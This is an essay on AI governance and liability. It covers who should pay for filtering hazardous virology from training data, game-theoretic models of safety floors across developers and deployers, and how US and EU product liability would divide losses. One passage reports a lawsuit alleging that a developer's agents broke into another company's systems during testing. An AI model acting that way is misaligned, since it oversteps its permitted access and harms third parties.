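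Checking each laboratory only once would also save money. If six developers each vetted the same 5,000 laboratories at $1,000 a check, they would spend $30 million in total, while a shared register would cost $5 million. These numbers are assumed, but any shared scheme would avoid some repeated work. The public should probably pay for the basic register, since vaccines and protection from attacks benefit people who never buy access to the model. Laboratories should still pay to secure their own accounts and machines, because they control them.

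A register would be a valuable target for attackers, and one mistaken approval could give the wrong person access to several models at once. Developers would therefore need to keep monitoring approved users. Applicants would also need a quick way to appeal a refusal, or the register would only move the delays elsewhere.

### What would be fair

Efficiency is only one reason for choosing who pays. Calabresi and Melamed also consider how wealth should be distributed and what they call other justice reasons, though they admit it is hard to say what the last group includes. In his book, Shavell leaves distribution out of the main analysis because governments can correct it through taxes and transfers. For convenience, he also leaves out the idea that a wrongdoer should compensate the victim, though he accepts that people care about it.

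The tax argument is weaker for foundation models than for traffic accidents because a developer in one country may expose people everywhere to a risk, and no single tax system can compensate them all. If a rule makes the developer's shareholders richer and leaves foreign victims with the losses, taxes are unlikely to correct this later.

One fairness principle is that those who profit from an activity should pay for its dangers. Shavell's 1980 article gives an economic reason for a similar rule. If taxi firms must pay for all the accidents they cause, fares include the expected losses, and passengers take fewer marginal trips. In AI, the fairness principle would charge developers and deployers that earn money from risky models. Oddly, it would not charge a non-profit that publishes a dangerous model for free and earns nothing, even though the non-profit may create a large risk.

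Another principle is that whoever created the risk should pay. The developer chose to train on the hazardous text, which is a good reason to charge it for the original model. A laboratory that later restored the knowledge created a new risk and should be responsible for it. The attacker is most to blame, but may be dead, unknown or unable to pay for even a small part of the damage.

The frontier developer is often the party most able to pay, since it can cover a filtering bill of 0.2% of its training cost more easily than a small clinic can pay for a repair. But a multinational bank may use a model from a small university group, for which filtering could cost 18% of the training bill. If the law assigned costs by wealth alone, the bank would pay for a decision it had no part in, and the group would have less reason to filter carefully.

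These principles and efficiency mostly assign the cost to the same party when a large company trains a model and sells access to it. That company profits from the model, created the original risk, can afford to filter, and can do so most cheaply. The results differ more for small developers and free models, where there is a good case for using public money.

### Public money for shared filters

A good filter is expensive to design but cheap for another developer to reuse, so each developer has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. The victims would contribute if they could, but they are strangers who can't bargain, so a government would have to contribute on their behalf.

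The work by O'Brien and colleagues is already partly an example of this. Seven of its ten authors held posts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the team released its code, data and models, so other developers can build on its pipeline instead of starting from scratch.

The WMDP questions cost more than $200,000 to write, and the computing contract for the filtering experiments came to $476,000. If 20 developers each repeated work on that scale, they would spend about $13.5 million in total, compared with about $676,000 for doing it once. The real saving would be smaller, because each developer would still have to adapt the filter to its own data and test its own model.

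Sharing also has risks. If every developer used the same filter, every model would have the same gaps, and an attacker who found one could exploit it in all of them. A public list of hazardous terms and documents could also help someone decide what to read. A government could give the most sensitive material only to vetted developers and fund several independent filters instead of one.

Another objection to paying companies to make their own products safer is that it is unfair. Calabresi and Melamed point out that a society can give people a right for free and then pay them to limit its use, or it can make them buy the right. Both approaches may lead to similar behaviour, but they leave different people richer. Full public funding would treat developers as entitled to train on hazardous text, and taxpayers would have to pay them to stop.

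A reasonable compromise is for the public to pay for designing and testing shared filters, and for developers to pay for running them and checking their own results. A small group that publishes its weights for free might also need a grant to run the filters, because otherwise it might publish an unfiltered model or publish nothing.

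## How duties on one firm change what the other spends

When a law makes one firm spend more on safety, other firms may respond by spending less. If every hospital has to bring its model up to a legal standard, the developer can expect the hospitals to finish whatever work it leaves undone. In one recent mathematical model of the AI supply chain, a weak rule on deployers alone can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. In another recent model of the supply chain, minimum standards never lower safety.

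### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer and a specialist, a deployer that adapts the developer's model to a field such as medicine. Their game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue.
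3. The developer brings the model to a safety level of *s*₀.
4. The specialist raises safety to a final level of *s*₁, or walks away, in which case neither firm earns anything.

Safety is a single number, and revenue is proportional to its final level. The payoffs are:

Developer: δ*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs grow with the square of the safety work, so the first improvements are cheap and each later one costs more. Each firm pays for all of its own work but gets only part of the resulting revenue.

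The game extends one from *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), in which the firms invest in performance and there is no regulator. Specialists in that earlier game either improve the model, sell it without further work, or stay out of the market.

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety then earns the specialist 0.5 in revenue, and adding *x* units costs it *x*². It does best by adding 0.25, no matter how safe the model already is. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm's profit is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

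### How a weak rule can lower safety

Suppose a law requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the firms already reach, and puts this duty on the specialist alone. The developer can now spend nothing, because the specialist has to raise safety from 0 to 0.49 before it can sell the product. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, more than it did before. The specialist gets the same revenue but pays 0.49² = 0.2401 for the work, so it earns only 0.0049, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

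Without the law, cutting its spending to nothing would have reduced the developer's earnings from 0.1875 to 0.125, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25. The law removes this penalty by guaranteeing that the specialist will make up the shortfall.

A drop of 0.01 is small, but some weaker floors lower safety more. With these numbers, the developer gains by spending nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.37 therefore changes nothing, but one of 0.38 lowers safety by almost a quarter.

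Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both firms share the revenue. Such a floor must be below the safety level the firms would have reached without it. When the developer takes a larger share of the revenue, a wider range of floors backfires and safety falls further.

Letting the firms renegotiate their shares does not solve the problem. If they respond to the floor of 0.49 by choosing the split that maximises their joint profit, the developer takes 87.75% of the revenue and invests 0.245. It earns about 0.37, the specialist earns nothing, and safety is still 0.49. In the paper's second version, from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares and found backfiring under all three bargaining rules they tried.

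In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the developer to a food supplier. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and suppliers had no duties, the suppliers could relax their own checks and rely on the restaurants to catch problems. Laufer also notes that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. It shows that backfiring is possible, but not how often it happens.

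### Why two floors can help both firms

The table shows the three most important cases. It also shows a strict floor on the specialist alone and a floor on the developer alone, both worked out from the same formulas.

| Floor | Safety after the developer | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
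| 1 on the specialist | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors on both firms, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more than it would without any rule. No other combination of investments gives them a higher joint profit. The firms would still need a law to make them invest this much, even though doing so is profitable for both.

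Neither firm can trust the other to do its part. Suppose they agree to reach these levels without a law, and the developer keeps its promise by bringing the model to 0.5. The specialist has promised to add another 0.5, but once the developer has spent its money, the specialist earns 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it keeps its promise. The developer then earns 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it invests only 0.25, and the agreement collapses.

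The floors solve this by making both promises binding. The developer can spend more because it knows that the specialist must too. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device. They prove that requiring both firms to spend slightly more than they would without regulation raises both firms' profits, however they share the revenue, as long as each gets some.

A strict floor on the specialist alone also brings safety to 1, so backfiring is not a reason to reject strict rules. However, the developer does only enough work to keep the specialist in the market and takes all the profit, so any further cost would drive the specialist out. A floor on the developer alone never backfires, but in this example the developer earns less than it would with no rule, and the specialist gets a safer starting model at no extra cost.

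A detailed contract could achieve the same result as the two floors if each firm could check the other's work and a court could check both. That would be hard for data filtering because deployers cannot inspect the training data.

### When the price depends on the work left to do

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) starts from different assumptions. One developer sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer first invests in safety, then negotiates an access fee with each deployer. The deployers can then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

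Tsoy takes the risk of accidents from scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the amount of training data and a model's errors. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is:

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

The developer supplies *n* examples for safety training and the deployer supplies *k*. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's examples because they are less relevant to the deployer's task. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as safety training increases, *b* measures how much the deployer loses from them, and *a* covers the costs that more safety training cannot reduce.

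Every deployer in this model aims for a fixed total amount of safety. If its target is 100 and the developer's work is worth 40, the deployer adds 60; if the developer's work is worth only 10, it adds 90. A legal floor of 90 on total safety would change nothing, because the deployer already aims higher. A floor of 120 would make deployers do more, and Tsoy proves that the developer would then spend at least as much as before. A floor on the developer's own work can lead deployers to do less, but it never lowers the total.

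The market can still produce too little safety, because an improvement to the original model saves money for every deployer but the developer collects only part of the saving through its fees. Suppose the developer charges subscriptions and has enough bargaining power to collect half. If ρ is also 0.5 and the deployers still do some safety work themselves, the developer supplies only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's total profit. The deployers would all gain by paying it to do more, but this does not happen when each negotiates separately.

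Competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. But competition also leaves deployers with less to gain from each improvement, so more competition does not always mean more safety.

In this economic model, a very strict minimum standard can also lead deployers to stop using the foundation model or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy could help reduce the developer's underinvestment, and that a government could recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit. This is another argument for public spending on shared filters, although it is based on benefits to the firms rather than protection for third parties.

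### Why one model backfires and the other does not

Tsoy says the difference arises because the earlier game uses quadratic costs and does not directly model competition or bargaining. The formulas suggest that competition matters less than two other assumptions.

The models by Laufer and colleagues and by Tsoy differ in how the deployer responds when the developer cuts back on safety. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the deployer normally adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so any cut by the developer lowers both final safety and the developer's own revenue. A safety floor forces the deployer to fill the gap. Tsoy's deployers fill the gap even without a floor, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to shift the work to them. The number of rivals affects the level of safety deployers aim for, but not whether they top up to it.

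The other assumption is about when the firms settle the price. In Laufer's model, the firms agree on their shares before anyone invests. If the developer then does less, the specialist has more work to do but gets the same share. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, and a deployer that faces more safety work will pay less for access. The developer therefore loses money when it leaves work to others. Either assumption is probably enough to prevent backfiring.

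A bank that negotiates a large contract can demand a discount if the model needs extra work, much like one of Tsoy's deployers. The retailer with the customer-service chatbot is closer to Laufer's specialist. It probably pays the list price, which one small customer's safety costs will not change, although the developer may also lose business if enough small customers leave.

Neither paper tests its model on real firms, so the choice between them depends on how well their assumptions fit. Both assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor. That is a strong assumption for hazardous knowledge, since a foundation model can do badly on a test of that knowledge while still having it in its weights.

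### When liability becomes a higher fee

The fees in Tsoy's model also affect who ends up paying. In the main version, only deployers pay for accidents. In an extension, the law moves part of that liability to the developer without increasing the total. The firms' investments and profits stay the same, and the access fee rises to cover the developer's new costs.

Suppose a hospital expects to pay $100,000 a year for accidents, and a new law makes the developer pay half of that amount. The developer raises the hospital's annual access fee by $50,000. The hospital now pays $50,000 less in damages and $50,000 more for access, so it is no better off. Coase's example of the rancher and the farmer uses the same reasoning, with a bargain between them instead of an access fee.

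If the law instead creates new liability, the firms have more to lose from accidents, which is a reason to invest in safety. But their business also becomes less profitable, which is a reason to invest less. Safety improves if the firms can prevent most of the new losses at reasonable cost. If they can't, the law may mainly shrink the market.

Deployers also pass costs back to the developer. In Tsoy's model with subscription fees and equal bargaining power, if a new duty costs a hospital $10,000 and brings it no benefit, the fee it pays the developer falls by $5,000. The developer therefore bears half the cost of a duty that the law places entirely on the hospital.

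The developer has trouble passing on the cost of filtering because it has already paid that cost when negotiations begin, so it cannot credibly threaten to withdraw the model unless the deployer reimburses it. It can charge for whatever the filtering saves the deployer, but a retailer, for example, saves almost nothing when a model lacks virology knowledge. If the developer did recover the estimated $420,000 filtering bill evenly from 1,000 deployers, each would pay $420. Recovering a $120 million repair after training would require $120,000 from each, which many small deployers would refuse to pay.

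Full pass-through also depends on a paying customer and a contract the firms can adjust. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise. Tsoy expects competition among developers to lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged. Firms can also shift losses between themselves with indemnities and insurance, so a court judgment against one firm doesn't reliably show who finally pays.

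### What changes when the victims are strangers

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that scaling laws can describe. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice hears complaints and loses customers. An attack with a biological weapon would be extremely rare, most of its victims would not be customers of either firm or deal with them in any other way, and the damage could far exceed the firms' combined assets.

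Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises with safety, which is also hard to defend here. Buyers do not always pay even for their own safety. Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for $9 extra in 1956 and promoted them in a safety campaign, but gained no competitive edge. The retailer has even less reason to pay extra, because removing virology from its chatbot mostly protects people who will never use the chatbot, while a seat belt protects its buyer.

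If safety earns nothing, neither firm in Laufer's game invests in it without a rule. Safety therefore starts at zero, and a minimum safety requirement on the specialist cannot lower it. In the June version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues write more generally that regulation could not backfire if the firms invested only in performance. Applying this to hazardous knowledge is an inference, because the paper does not discuss weapons.

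The developer still has an incentive to leave the work to others. The June version lets firms earn money from performance as well as safety. Suppose that customers pay for performance as in the earlier example and pay nothing for safety, and that work on one does not affect the cost of the other. Without a rule, each firm earns 0.1875 and safety is zero. A floor of 0.4 on the specialist raises safety to 0.4, but the specialist spends 0.16 to meet it and keeps only 0.0275, while the developer does no safety work and still earns 0.1875.

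That example assumes that both firms can do the work at the same cost. If the specialist's costs were 72 times as high, as the rough comparison of filtering with later repair suggested, it could not afford to meet the floor alone and would leave the market, and the developer would lose its revenue. To keep the specialist as a customer, the developer would bring the model to about 0.35 itself. A duty on deployers can therefore put pressure on the developer, provided that deployers have no cheaper way to comply. If a low test score were enough to comply, deployers could use a cheap unlearning method that only suppressed the knowledge, and the developer could again leave the work to them.

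Tsoy's formulas give a similar starting point, if they apply at all. When deployers lose nothing from an attack on strangers, *b* is zero for that risk, and nobody invests in preventing it without a rule. A floor on deployers then makes the developer's help valuable to them, because one improvement to the original model saves all of them some work. With the earlier values of 0.5 for bargaining power and ρ, and the same cost per example for both kinds of firm, the developer starts to contribute once it has more than four deployers. If the floor is 100, the developer does all the work once it has 400 deployers, assuming the model remains profitable.

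Both models therefore imply that hazardous knowledge needs a rule, but they differ on whether a rule for deployers would make the developer act. In Tsoy's version, the developer acts because it expects to charge for its work later. Relying on this is risky for data filtering, because the developer has to filter before training, when it may not know who its customers will be, and those customers will have trouble checking what it did. A duty on the developer itself does not depend on the developer expecting to be paid for filtering.

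The argument for commitment is also weaker when customers don't pay for safety. In the original example, two floors made both firms richer because customers paid for the extra safety. Without that revenue, each floor only adds to the firms' costs, and they have no financial reason to welcome the rule. They might still support it if they feared that an attack would lead to a ban on their products, but neither model includes that possibility.

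Several large developers say they already filter their training data, so safety spending starts above zero. If they filter partly because customers or investors reward it, a weak standard for deployers could still backfire. A developer might assume that deployers will now deal with the problem, and filter less thoroughly. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the developer to clean the original weights and giving deployers separate duties for their documents, tools and users, so that a deployer's compliance would not count towards the developer's duty.

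## How product liability divides the loss

Product liability, the part of tort law that covers injuries from defective goods, makes firms pay after the harm, whereas a safety floor makes them spend beforehand. Suppose a developer trained its model on a lot of hazardous virology and published the weights. The vaccine laboratory fine-tuned a copy on its own research and left it on a badly secured machine. An attacker stole that copy and used it to build a weapon, and the victims now sue the developer and the laboratory.

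No court appears to have decided a case like this. Lawyers would have to argue from cases about chatbots, fertiliser and a book on mushrooms.

### Is a model a product?

Most American product liability law is state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarized the rules in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), which many courts follow. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count as products when they are distributed and used in a similar way.

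A model is intangible and mostly produces text. In Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after they relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be.

More recent rulings are better for victims. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), in which a federal judge treated an entire chatbot as a product and was not prepared, at that stage, to call its output speech. Most other courts have looked at one feature at a time. In K.G.M. v. Meta, for example, the judge treated beauty filters and failures of age verification as design choices, so they were not protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from claims over what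 their users post. A jury later awarded compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google.

These are trial-court decisions, which other courts do not have to follow. The defendants in Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

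A developer would argue that an answer about viruses is like a page of the mushroom book. The victims could reply that they object to how the developer built the model, and that selecting training data is as much a design choice as including a beauty filter. This is a good reply, but a court that accepted it would still have to find the design defective before holding the developer liable.

### Was leaving the knowledge in a defect?

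Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the harm the alternative would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

Filtering the training data is an obvious alternative design, and it would cost an estimated 0.2% of the training bill for a $200 million model. The developer would probably not contest the cost, but it would have better arguments on three other points.

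- Timing: a court judges a design by what was feasible when the developer sold it. Detailed results on filtering for hazardous biology came out only in 2025, so a developer that trained its model in 2022 is harder to blame than one that did so in 2026.
- Usefulness: the filtered model would have been worse for vaccine research. The victims could answer that the developer might have sold a filtered model to the public and a full one to approved laboratories.
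- Causation: the victims have to show that a filtered model would have prevented this attack. The attacker might have used a rival's model, and the laboratory's fine-tuning might have taught a filtered model the same virology.

Causation is probably the hardest of these for the victims to prove. An attacker who runs a stolen copy leaves no logs on the developer's servers, so the victims may be unable to show what the model contributed.

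The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has drafted a law for American states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would treat a frontier model as a product however the developer delivers it. The developer would have to keep its test results and other safety records for at least six years, and if it couldn't produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer.

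To decide whether a model is defective, courts would consider the developer's testing, refusal training and output filters. The bill does not list filtering the training data as a factor, although a court could consider that too. It does list how well safeguards survive fine-tuning, which would help show when hazardous knowledge has only been suppressed, not removed.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would do nearly the opposite. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. If such a developer left hazardous knowledge in a model through ordinary carelessness, it would not have to compensate the victims.

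### When the model is a component

A foundation model is often one component of a larger product, such as a hospital's software. Section 5 of the Restatement limits the component maker's liability when the finished product injures someone. The maker is liable if the component itself was defective and that defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

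A firm that sells a non-defective valve is not liable when a customer fits it to the wrong boiler, unless the firm helped design the boiler. Giving ordinary technical advice usually does not make the firm liable.

If the developer filtered its model well and the laboratory put the knowledge back, the developer has a strong defence under section 5. It would lose that defence if its engineers had helped the laboratory choose the hazardous papers and run the fine-tuning. If the developer left the knowledge in without good reason, the victims can argue that the model was defective before the laboratory touched it. The rule therefore leads to roughly the same result as the least-cost avoider principle, but it has the drawback that a developer faces more liability risk if it works closely with its customers to make their products safer.

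A separate rule, the sophisticated-buyer defence, concerns warnings. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), an asbestos case, California's supreme court held that a supplier may rely on a buyer to warn people further down the chain if that reliance is reasonable. The buyer must already know of the particular danger or have had an adequate warning from the supplier.

A vaccine laboratory knows far more about viruses than most developers do, but it may not know that the developer suppressed some of the model's virology knowledge without removing it, or that harmless fine-tuning could bring it back. The developer would need to disclose this before it could rely on the laboratory's expertise. The defence would rarely apply to the retailer with the chatbot, which has no such expertise. In any case, a warning does not excuse a defective design when a safer one was feasible.

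### Later changes and crimes

A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that somebody else created after the sale. Many courts make an exception for changes the manufacturer could have foreseen, and fine-tuning is among the most foreseeable changes to an open model.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a laboratory that modified a model would replace the developer as manufacturer only if the change was not reasonably foreseeable, materially altered the model's abilities or risks, and caused the harm. The developer would have to prove all three. Routine fine-tuning and retrieval would not count, nor would any change that the developer should have known the release would enable. A developer that publishes its weights would therefore nearly always remain the manufacturer, even after a laboratory had deliberately added hazardous papers. That goes too far if the developer filtered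 carefully for hazardous knowledge, because only the laboratory could have prevented the change.

The attacker's crime may be a bigger obstacle for the victims. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the building's owner, the Port Authority, sued several fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. This precaution is similar to a developer filtering its training data. In Port Authority v. Arcadian (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the makers had no duty to stop a buyer from turning a safe raw material into a bomb, and that the bombers' actions broke the chain of causation.

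A model developer would rely heavily on that case, but the developer's position is weaker. Developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons and publish the results, so they can hardly say that nobody foresaw such a crime. The fertiliser was also no more dangerous than farmers expected, while a retailer does not expect its chatbot to explain how to make a virus more infectious. Still, the foreseeability of a crime does not automatically create a duty to prevent it, and American courts remain cautious about making one private party pay for murders committed by another.

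A Canadian case may test a similar question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a September 2026 claim in British Columbia that OpenAI failed to alert the police to threats on its platform before the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge. Reporting a dangerous user is closer to guarding a model than to removing knowledge from it.

### California's suit and the bills in Congress

California has sued OpenAI without using product liability law. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns the July cyberattack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the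 state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so California does not have to prove that a model is a product.

The complaint alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. If that is right, the developer itself can switch off suppression and guarding while the hacking skills stay in the weights, a weakness that removal does not share.

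The California Attorney General argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. But the suit would not settle how a developer and a deployer divide a loss, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. The state is also asking for court orders and civil penalties, which are different from compensation for victims.

Members of Congress have proposed several liability laws, none of which has passed. They differ in whom they would charge:

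- The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against both developers and deployers, according to the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place a duty of care on both, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
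- The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October 2026, concentrates on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them.

The SAFE AI Act is the broadest recent proposal in the House. According to its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news outlet Transformer. That wording fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than it fits hazardous knowledge, because a model that answers an attacker's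 question may be doing just what the user asked.

The sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would instead override state AI laws while creating a duty of care. If such a provision also covered state tort claims, victims could lose most of the arguments above.

### The new rules in the European Union

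The EU has answered some of the questions that American courts are still working out. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes firms liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a 1985 directive. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update can bring an older model under the new rules.

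The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now explicitly treats software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it through the cloud. Its recitals, or introductory notes, name AI systems as an example of software but exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. The directive clearly covers a developer that sells a chatbot. A developer that publishes only a file of weights could argue that the weights are closer to information, but this argument seems weak because the weights exist to run as software.

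The biggest open question under the European Union's new product liability law is whether hazardous knowledge counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which one recital links to lawful and readily predictable behaviour. Building a weapon is not lawful, so the developer would argue that its model was safe for every use the court should consider. The victims could cite another recital, under which a firm stays liable when a criminal exploits a security flaw in its product. But a security flaw is a fault in the product, and a model with knowledge of virology may be working exactly as its developer intended.

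The European Union's directive makes proof easier for victims than it is in most American cases. Once they have a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that the defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some cases.

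#### Components and modifications

If a manufacturer builds a defective model into its product, victims can claim against both the manufacturer and the developer. As under section 5 in the United States, the developer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions.

A laboratory becomes a manufacturer in its own right if it substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change qualifies only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one.

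The condition about foresight may have the odd effect of helping developers who assess risks carelessly. If the developer's risk assessment predicted that virologists would fine-tune the model on dangerous papers, the laboratory could argue that its change was not substantial and that the developer is still the only manufacturer. A developer who failed to predict this would find it easier to pass responsibility to the laboratory.

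It is also uncertain whether changes to an openly licensed model are within the developer's control. A change is within the developer's control if the developer authorises it, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model. Under the European Union's recitals, merely making a change technically possible is not consent, but an open licence expressly permits changes. Courts will have to decide whether that general permission covers every modification anyone makes.

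A modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that its change did not affect. This rule is easy to apply to a car with new brakes but much harder to apply to a model, because nobody can cleanly separate what each firm contributed. The laboratory, as the modifier, would have to prove that its change did not affect the defective part, and it might have to compare its copy with the developer's original to do so.

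A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps control of it after the sale, so it cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale from its software or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A developer that discovers hazardous knowledge after release and leaves the model unchanged therefore has a weak defense.

#### Free models and losses outside the directive

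The European Union's directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that gives its model away would normally be exempt, but a company that publishes a free model to attract customers probably would not be, because supply in the course of business counts as commercial even when nobody pays. A licence that bans certain uses may not qualify, because the recitals describe open-source licences as letting anyone run, change and share the software.

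A manufacturer that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, and the group that made the model is not. This protects free research, but it leaves the loss with a firm that had no influence over the training data.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Companies cannot claim, and financial losses that come without any such damage are not covered. Most of the cost of a cyberattack that shut down a chain of hospitals could therefore fall outside the directive, even if patients could claim for their injuries.

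The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with those losses by making it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims under national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over the matter in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

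Kokalari's answer only partly meets the point, because the AI Act regulates what firms do but does not give an injured company a claim for damages. The disagreement is also partly within parties. In Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, another centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the current law.

### Dividing an award of $100 million

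Suppose the victims win $100 million and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the laboratory and 10% to the attacker, who has no money.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, and the victims lose whatever a bankrupt party owes. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole award from any one party, which can then demand contributions from the others. The main rules give these results, in millions of dollars:

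| Rule | Developer | Laboratory | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Joint and several, developer pays first and absorbs the attacker's share | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Joint and several, laboratory pays first and absorbs the attacker's share | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Joint and several, the two firms split the attacker's share by fault | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Joint only for a party with more than 50% of the fault | 70 | 30 | 0 |
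| Joint only for economic losses, which make up half the award | 63.3 | 31.7 | 5 |

American states use versions of all these rules. California, for instance, generally limits joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but this limit doesn't apply to firms that sold the same defective product.

The differences look small because the attacker has only 10% of the fault, and few juries would assign a mass murderer so little. Suppose the attacker has 85%, the developer 10% and the laboratory 5%. Several liability then gives the victims only $15 million. So does the rule with a 50% threshold, because neither firm reaches it. Full joint and several liability still gives the victims $100 million. If the firms split the attacker's share in proportion to their own fault, the developer pays $66.7 million and the laboratory $33.3 million. When the harm results from a crime, the choice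 of rule can matter far more than whether the developer's share is 60% or 50%.

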